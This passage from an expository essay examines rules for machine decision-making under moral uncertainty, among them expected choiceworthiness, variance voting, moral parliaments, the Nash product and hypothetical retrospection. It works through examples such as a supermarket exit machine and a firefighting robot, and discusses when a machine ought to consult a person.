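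Both sides can accept that predicting people's judgements is useful. A machine that gives advice should be able to predict which acts people will find offensive and which they will disagree about, whatever it recommends. Disagreement is also a good reason to hand a decision back to a person, but a machine trained on majority labels can't detect it. The two sides disagree about whether the prediction should decide what the machine does. To let it decide, an engineer must also assume either that people are reliable about the question at hand or that following them is fair even when they are wrong. Each assumption may hold for some questions and fail for others. An engineer who sets the weight on "homeless" to zero has decided that both fail for that question, and she can't have learned this from the weights alone. If she wants the machine to account for uncertainty about what is right, she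 will have to give it credences in moral claims or theories, and decide where those come from.

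## Machines that assign probabilities to moral theories

Some engineers want a machine to act on the probabilities it assigns to moral theories instead of on a forecast of what people will say. The usual rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of an option's values under the different theories, weighted by the probability assigned to each theory.

Suppose the supermarket installs a machine at its exit that can either lock the door or let the man with the formula leave. The machine assigns a probability of 0.4 to a "need theory", on which feeding a hungry child matters enormously, and 0.6 to a "property theory", on which it is somewhat better to stop a thief.

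| Option | Need theory (0.4) | Property theory (0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let him go | 1000 | 40 | 400 + 24 = 424 |
| Lock the door | 10 | 60 | 4 + 36 = 40 |

MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that we should treat moral doubt like factual doubt. They imagine Sophie, who is certain that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt required different rules, she would have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

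### When the less credible theory wins

The machine lets the man go, although it gives more credence to the theory on which it should stop him. This may be reasonable, since people sensibly insure their houses against fires they don't expect. But with these values, it would let him go even if its credence in the need theory were only 0.02. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory with very little credence determines the decision because the values it assigns are so large.

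Infinite values make the problem worse. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Doug, who can save lives by lying but has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Any positive credence multiplied by infinity is infinite, so it seems he mustn't lie. But he should also have some credence in a theory on which letting those people die is infinitely wrong, and then neither option has a definite expected value. They reply that factual uncertainty raises the same problem, because everyone should have some credence in an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers. That is a fair defence of the analogy, but an engineer still needs a way for the machine to choose.

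The rule also requires both theories to use the same unit. A theory may imply that one gap between options is twice as large as another without fixing the size of the unit. If we divide the need theory's values by 100, they become 10 and 0.1, which represent the theory equally well. But with these values, letting the man go scores 28 and locking the door scores 36, so the machine locks the door.

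MacAskill and colleagues show that two moral theories can agree about something without that giving them a shared unit of value. Utilitarianism counts everyone's wellbeing equally, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to the worse off. Both imply that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, but saving one person can't serve as the unit because the exchange rate between the theories depends on who is saved. Suppose utilitarianism values a life at its length in years, and prioritarianism values it at the square root of that length. A drug that gives a 16-year-old nine more years of life is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism. For a 64-year-old, it is still worth 9 on utilitarianism but only about 0.54 on prioritarianism. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 16.5 in the second. MacAskill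 and colleagues think that many other theories can be compared, and they offer rules for those that can't.

### Following the most credible theory

A machine could avoid comparing theories by acting on the one it has the most credence in. This rule, called My Favourite Theory, would make it lock the door. But if an engineer notices that the property theory has two versions, which differ only about lost umbrellas, and gives each a credence of 0.3, the need theory becomes the favourite. The machine then lets the man go, even though nobody's views about theft have changed.

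Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend a version of the rule, count two theories as one only if they imply the same verdict on every choice the person will face. MacAskill and colleagues object that the favourite theory would then almost always have a tiny credence. A theory with 2 per cent could overrule 98 slightly different rivals with 1 per cent each, even if all the rivals recommended the same act.

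Choosing the option that is most likely to be permissible avoids this problem, because the property theory's versions still total 0.6 however finely we divide them. But this rule takes no account of how much is at stake. In another of the book's examples, Susan can give a drug to a person, give it to a chimpanzee, or divide it between them. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. Dividing the drug is slightly wrong on both views, while each of the other options is permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. Dividing it seems the sensible choice even though Susan is certain that it is wrong, but neither rule allows it.

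### Giving each theory an equal say

Another approach is to rescale the theories so that each has influence in proportion to its credence. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. This gives too much influence to theories that sort acts into only two classes. Suppose someone has 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If we apply Lockhart's method to all possible choices, a single lie is as bad on the first theory as that outcome is on the second, so she mustn't lie even to save her family from a murderer.

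MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance voting, which gives each theory's values the same spread. For each theory, we subtract the average value from each option's value and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average. We then weight the results by our credence in each theory and add them up. With only two options, each theory gives +1 to the better one and −1 to the worse, so locking the door wins with a score of 0.2, against −0.2 for the alternative.

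The method becomes more useful when a compromise is available. Suppose the machine can also let the man leave and charge the goods to a hardship fund. This option is worth 900 on the need theory and 58 on the property theory.

| Option | Need theory, rescaled | Property theory, rescaled | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let him go | 0.82 | −1.41 | −0.52 |
| Lock the door | −1.41 | 0.82 | −0.07 |
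| Charge the fund | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The fund wins because it is nearly the best option on both theories. On the original numbers, simply letting him go would still have the higher expected choiceworthiness, at 424 to about 395.

The argument for using variance is that a theory should have no influence if it values every option equally. We can measure a theory's influence by how far its values are from being equal, a distance proportional to their standard deviation. Some theories only rank options, however, so they have no meaningful variance. For those, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule, which gives an option a point for each option it beats and weights the points by credence. In our case, locking the door would win with 1.2 points to the fund's 1.0, because the rule doesn't count how close the fund comes to being best on each theory.

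Variance voting can also depend on options that the machine would never choose. Suppose shooting the man is added to the original two options, and is worth 0 on the need theory and −1000 on the property theory. The property theory's values are now so spread out that rescaling almost eliminates its preference for locking the door, and the machine lets the man go. Rescaling over a wide range of possible choices, not just those at the door, would reduce this effect, but someone would have to decide which choices to include.

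### A parliament of theories

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and then vote. In the supermarket case, the property theory would have 60 of the 100 seats and could outvote the need theory. Bostrom proposed that the delegates act as if an option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the vote, to give minorities some bargaining power.

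If each side voted for its favourite, the delegates would expect a 40 per cent chance that the machine lets the man go and a 60 per cent chance that it locks the door. This gamble is worth 0.4 × 1000 + 0.6 × 10 = 406 on the need theory and 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 52 on the property theory. The hardship fund is worth 900 and 58, so both sides do better by agreeing to it. We never compare the need theory's units with the property theory's. Delegates can also trade across decisions, giving way on questions that matter little to them in return for support on others. The main difficulty for an engineer is that the result depends on how the bargaining works, which the basic proposal does not specify.

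### Adding or multiplying

Economists have a simpler way to model bargaining, called the Nash product. We raise each theory's value for an option to the power of that theory's credence, then multiply the results instead of adding them. In our case, letting the man go scores about 145, locking the door 29 and charging the fund 174. Changing a theory's unit multiplies every option's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But moving a theory's zero point can change the ranking. If we add 10,000 to all the need theory's values, they still represent the same preferences, but locking the door now beats letting the man go.

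Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which method people find more reasonable for settling disputes between groups. Participants read three health proposals that would affect three equally large groups differently, such as by reducing the cost of a medical visit, and picked "the best compromise". One proposal might save two groups $101 each and the third group $1, while another saves every group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has a much larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

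When the product and the sum favoured different options, participants who saw only the numbers chose the option with the largest product 54 per cent of the time and the one with the largest sum 17 per cent. With a chart designed to make the sums easy to see, these figures were 76 and 12 per cent. The charts probably helped people understand the task, because when both methods favoured the same option, participants without a chart chose it only 42 per cent of the time, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The product also matched participants' choices better than a rule that maximised the smallest benefit or a sum with a penalty for inequality.

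Moore and colleagues chose cases that would separate the two methods. The methods disagreed in only 162 of the 19,657 scenarios from which the researchers drew their main set, and in about 0.7 per cent of cases in Moral Machine data. In a collection of everyday dilemmas with weighted values, they disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5 per cent). The choice of method would therefore rarely affect any given decision, but it could change many of the decisions made by a widely used machine.

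In the experiment, American adults judged fairness between people. Leaving one group of patients with almost nothing is unfair to them, but, as Sepielli has pointed out, nobody can be unfair to a theory. The results are therefore most relevant to a machine whose credences represent groups of citizens. If the credences measure how likely each theory is to be true, it is less clear why the machine should spread the benefits among theories.

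### From theory to software

Kyle Bogosian proposed in 2017 that machines should maximise expected choiceworthiness, calculated from a set of credences in moral theories and each theory's values. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) gives his two main reasons: moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together, and any single theory is unlikely to be right when experts disagree widely. Bogosian proposed how to design such machines but did not test a working one.

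Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent is given a fixed credence in each moral theory and, for each theory, a function that scores every action in every situation. From these it computes a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation, given the later choices that each action will lead to.

They tried two ways of combining the theories. In Nash voting, the system trains a sub-agent for each theory, gives each the same budget of votes to use over a series of decisions, and weights the votes by credence. A sub-agent can save its votes for important decisions. But if the door is the only decision, each sub-agent puts all its votes on its favourite option, and the machine locks the door by 0.6 to 0.4. Raising the need theory's 1000 to a million would make no difference. The machine also couldn't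 choose the hardship fund, because neither theory ranks it first. Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge both flaws.

Their second method adapts variance voting to sequences of choices. It rescales each theory's long-term scores by their average variance in the situations the agent meets. Compromises become possible because the sub-agents can't exaggerate their preferences to win a vote.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested the methods in small grid worlds based on trolley problems. Moral uncertainty helped curb the extreme behaviour that can come from following a single theory. Nash voting was less sensitive to irrelevant options than variance voting, but its training often failed to settle on a stable solution. Some such trade-off is unavoidable, because Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting system without a dictator or an element of chance must sometimes either choose an option when every voter prefers another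 or let an irrelevant option change the result. The tests show that software can apply these rules in toy cases, where the programmers have already written down what each theory values.

### Removing the extremes

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate the problem with a firefighting robot. It can enter the right room, where one person has collapsed, or the left room, which has a 50 per cent chance of containing four people. Under utilitarianism, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2. Under a theory with a near-absolute duty to rescue someone in plain sight, the left room scores −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The robot has credence 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in the other theory, but expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so it enters the right room.

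Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives that take the same inputs. One drops the most extreme values before averaging, and the other uses the median, the value with half the credence on either side. The medians here are −1 and −2, so the robot goes left. They tested the methods by mathematical proof, not on a robot. They prove that, on their definition of fanaticism, expected choiceworthiness is as fanatical as a rule can be, the first alternative is less fanatical, and the median isn't fanatical at all.

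However, the median can favour an act despite a high credence that it is seriously wrong. If the robot had credence 0.51 in a theory on which an act was slightly better than the alternative, and 0.49 in one on which it was an atrocity, the median would favour the act. The example also depends on the number 10,000. If the two theories share a scale, as the proofs assume, then a 1 per cent chance of doing something thousands of times worse is a good reason for caution. If they don't, that number can't be used to compare them.

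*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026), the most recent of these proposals, keeps the robot but lets its credences depend on the situation. The robot chooses between an unconscious patient and a store of insulin in a country under blockade. Its credence in each theory depends on the share of people who support that theory and on a factor between 0 and 1 for each theory and action. The robot has little time to predict whether the blockade will end, so a factor of 0.1 reduces its credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates saving the insulin.

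Szabo and Modgil prove that such a machine can choose an option that every theory ranks lower. For example, two theories with equal credence might value option A at 10 and 2, and option B at 9 and 1, so both favour A. But if we multiply the first theory's credence by 0.1 for A only, and rescale the credences to add up to 1, A scores about 2.7 and B scores 5. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every group reverses when we combine the groups, and argue that the machine's choice needn't be a fault.

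The robot seems to have applied its uncertainty to the moral theories when it should have applied it to the facts. Whether the blockade will end is a factual question, and a poor forecast doesn't make utilitarianism any less likely to be true. The robot could instead lower its estimate of how many lives the insulin will save, or widen its range of estimates. It would then evaluate the rescue under each theory using the same uncertain facts, and wouldn't have to choose an option that all the theories rank lower.

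### Imagining how a choice will look afterwards

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested judging an action by imagining each way it might turn out and asking whether the decision would still seem defensible. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues turned this into a program in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023). Its inputs are the possible actions, the probability of each action's possible outcomes, and what each moral theory values or forbids.

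One example offers a choice between an apple and a coin toss that might win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can say she had a good chance of something far better than an apple, but someone who takes the apple can't defend giving up that chance. The program represents each outcome as an argument for the action that led to it. An outcome counts against an action if it violates a moral theory that a rival outcome doesn't, and the action made such a violation more likely. The program chooses the action least likely to produce such an indefensible outcome.

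Kolker and colleagues tested the method on an automated library, using a theory based on consequences and one based on prohibitions, first separately and then together. They report that it worked with both and could give understandable reasons for its choices. One advantage is that the engineer doesn't have to say how many apples a holiday is worth, and can instead put holidays in a higher class than apples. But if any gain in a higher class outweighs every gain in a lower one, a tiny chance of a holiday may outweigh a certain apple, which brings back something like fanaticism.

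*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to sequences of actions. Its test case is Hal, who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. Each hour he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying. His own supply arrives after two hours, so waiting gives him a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 chance of surviving. If he takes Carla's insulin, the probability is 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. If each death counts as −10, the expected value is −5 for taking the insulin and −8.4 for waiting.

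A theory that counts only deaths favours taking the insulin, and a rule against theft favours waiting. The planner takes a ranking of the theories, with ties allowed, and searches for a plan that is as defensible as possible afterwards. It uses probabilities for Hal's and Carla's survival but not for the theories, so engineers don't have to invent credences. However, a ranking can't represent being only slightly more confident in one theory than in another.

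### Where the credences come from

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the designer's own beliefs or a survey of the people affected to set the credences. Szabo and colleagues treat a theory's credence as the degree to which a society supports it. But a theory's share of supporters, like the share of people who condemn the theft, is evidence about the truth only if people are reliable. Kolker and colleagues note that most people don't consciously rely on a single theory, so a survey that asked everyone to choose one would misrepresent most of them.

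Experts may be more reliable about theories, but a machine would need an estimate of how much more. A language model could instantly supply credences for any theory an engineer named. But in Wasson and colleagues' study, reversing the order of two moral violations usually changed the pattern of a model's answers about which was worse, so a credence taken from such a model might depend on the wording of the question. An engineer could look for this problem with a test like the one in *Incoherent by Design?*, which checks whether a model applies one ethical stance consistently when the wording of a problem changes.

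An engineer who can't settle on exact credences can check how much they matter. In the supermarket case, expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer for any credence in the need theory above 0.02. A survey that moved that credence from 0.3 to 0.5 would not change the answer, but halving the value of feeding the child relative to property would double the threshold. With numbers like these, justifying the values is more important than justifying the credences, and none of these systems provides a way to choose them.

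### When to ask a person

MacAskill and colleagues extend a standard method for valuing factual information to moral questions. The value of an answer is the expected choiceworthiness of deciding after hearing it, minus the expected choiceworthiness of deciding now. The machine should ask a question when its answer is worth more than the delay and trouble of asking.

Their main example is a charitable foundation with $10 million. It could spend the money on malaria nets, which would provide 100,000 extra years of healthy human life, or on campaigns to free hens from cages. Its director is 99 per cent sure that freeing hens has no value, but she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that each hen freed for a year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If it is, the campaigns would be worth 3.8 million human years. She should choose the nets now, since the campaigns have an expected value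 of only 38,000. But learning for certain which view is right would be worth 0.01 × (3,800,000 − 100,000) = 37,000 human years, or $3.7 million at the price of the nets. Learning only what most philosophers thought would still be worth about $2.3 million if they were right 90 per cent of the time.

In the supermarket case, the same method gives a fanatical machine worryingly little reason to ask for advice. With perfect advice about which theory was true, the machine would let the man go if it was the need theory and lock the door otherwise, for an expected value of 0.4 × 1000 + 0.6 × 60 = 436. That is only 12 units more than the value of deciding now. Advice from the store manager is worth nothing unless she is right about the theories more than 97 per cent of the time, because otherwise the machine will let the man go whatever she says. If the machine used variance voting with the same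 two options, a manager who was right 80 per cent of the time could change its decision.

The calculation relies on the machine's own values and credences, so it can't show whether those are mistaken. It would be safer for the machine to ask a person whenever reasonable methods disagree. Here one method leads to letting the man go, another to locking the door and a third to the fund, so the machine has good reason to call the manager. The robot in the burning building may not have time to ask, so its designers would need to settle such disagreements in advance.

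### Objections to hedging

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson reject the idea that what we ought to do depends on our moral doubts. Harman argues that moral ignorance doesn't generally excuse wrongdoing. A man who is almost certain that wives should obey their husbands, and treats his wife accordingly, maximises expected choiceworthiness given his beliefs, but he still seems to act badly.

One reply is that the rule could use the credences a person ought to have, given her evidence, instead of those she has. MacAskill and colleagues leave this choice open. They also distinguish what someone should do given her beliefs from whether she is to blame. Harman's objection is still a useful warning to engineers, because a machine that follows the rule perfectly can still behave terribly if its credences are indefensible.

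Weatherson thinks that a good person cares directly about things like her friends and other people's suffering, and that there is something wrong with caring about rightness as such. This objection seems weaker when applied to machines, which can follow a rule for moral doubt whatever motives they have, if any. Someone who thinks the machine should simply do what is right still has to say which theory to program.

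He also distrusts arguments that we should act as if a view were true merely because it might be. For example, if there is any chance that Peter Singer is right that we must give much of our income to the poor, and giving is permissible even if he is wrong, then it seems that we should give. MacAskill and colleagues share the suspicion but think the argument misapplies the rule. If Singer is wrong, a person may have good reason to spend the money on herself or her family. By their rough estimate, she should give if her credence in Singer's view is at least 10 per cent, and may keep the money if it is below 1 per cent. This answers the objection when the stakes are moderate, but not when a theory assigns enormous values to the outcomes.

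In "Against Moral Hedging" (2015), Nissan-Rozen argues that we can't plausibly take moral and factual uncertainty into account at the same time. The firefighting robot shows how the two can interfere, because its choice of room can depend on which uncertainty it averages over first. Suppose it has credence 0.4 in a theory that ranks options by expected lives saved, and 0.6 in a cautious theory that ranks them by their worst result. Both theories agree on the value of every outcome once the facts are known. If the robot averages over the theories for each possible set of facts, and then over the facts, the left room is worth 2 lives and the right room 1, so the cautious theory has no influence and the robot enters the left room. If it instead applies each theory to the whole gamble and then averages over the theories, the left room is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 and the right room is still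 worth 1, so it enters the right room.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that Nissan-Rozen's argument depends on a principle he calls Standard Dominance, and that someone unsure how cautious morality requires her to be should not accept it. For the robot, the natural solution is to let each theory evaluate the whole gamble, because moral theories disagree about how much risk to take with people's lives. An engineer who first averages over uncertainty about the facts has already decided that question in favour of the theory that counts expected lives.
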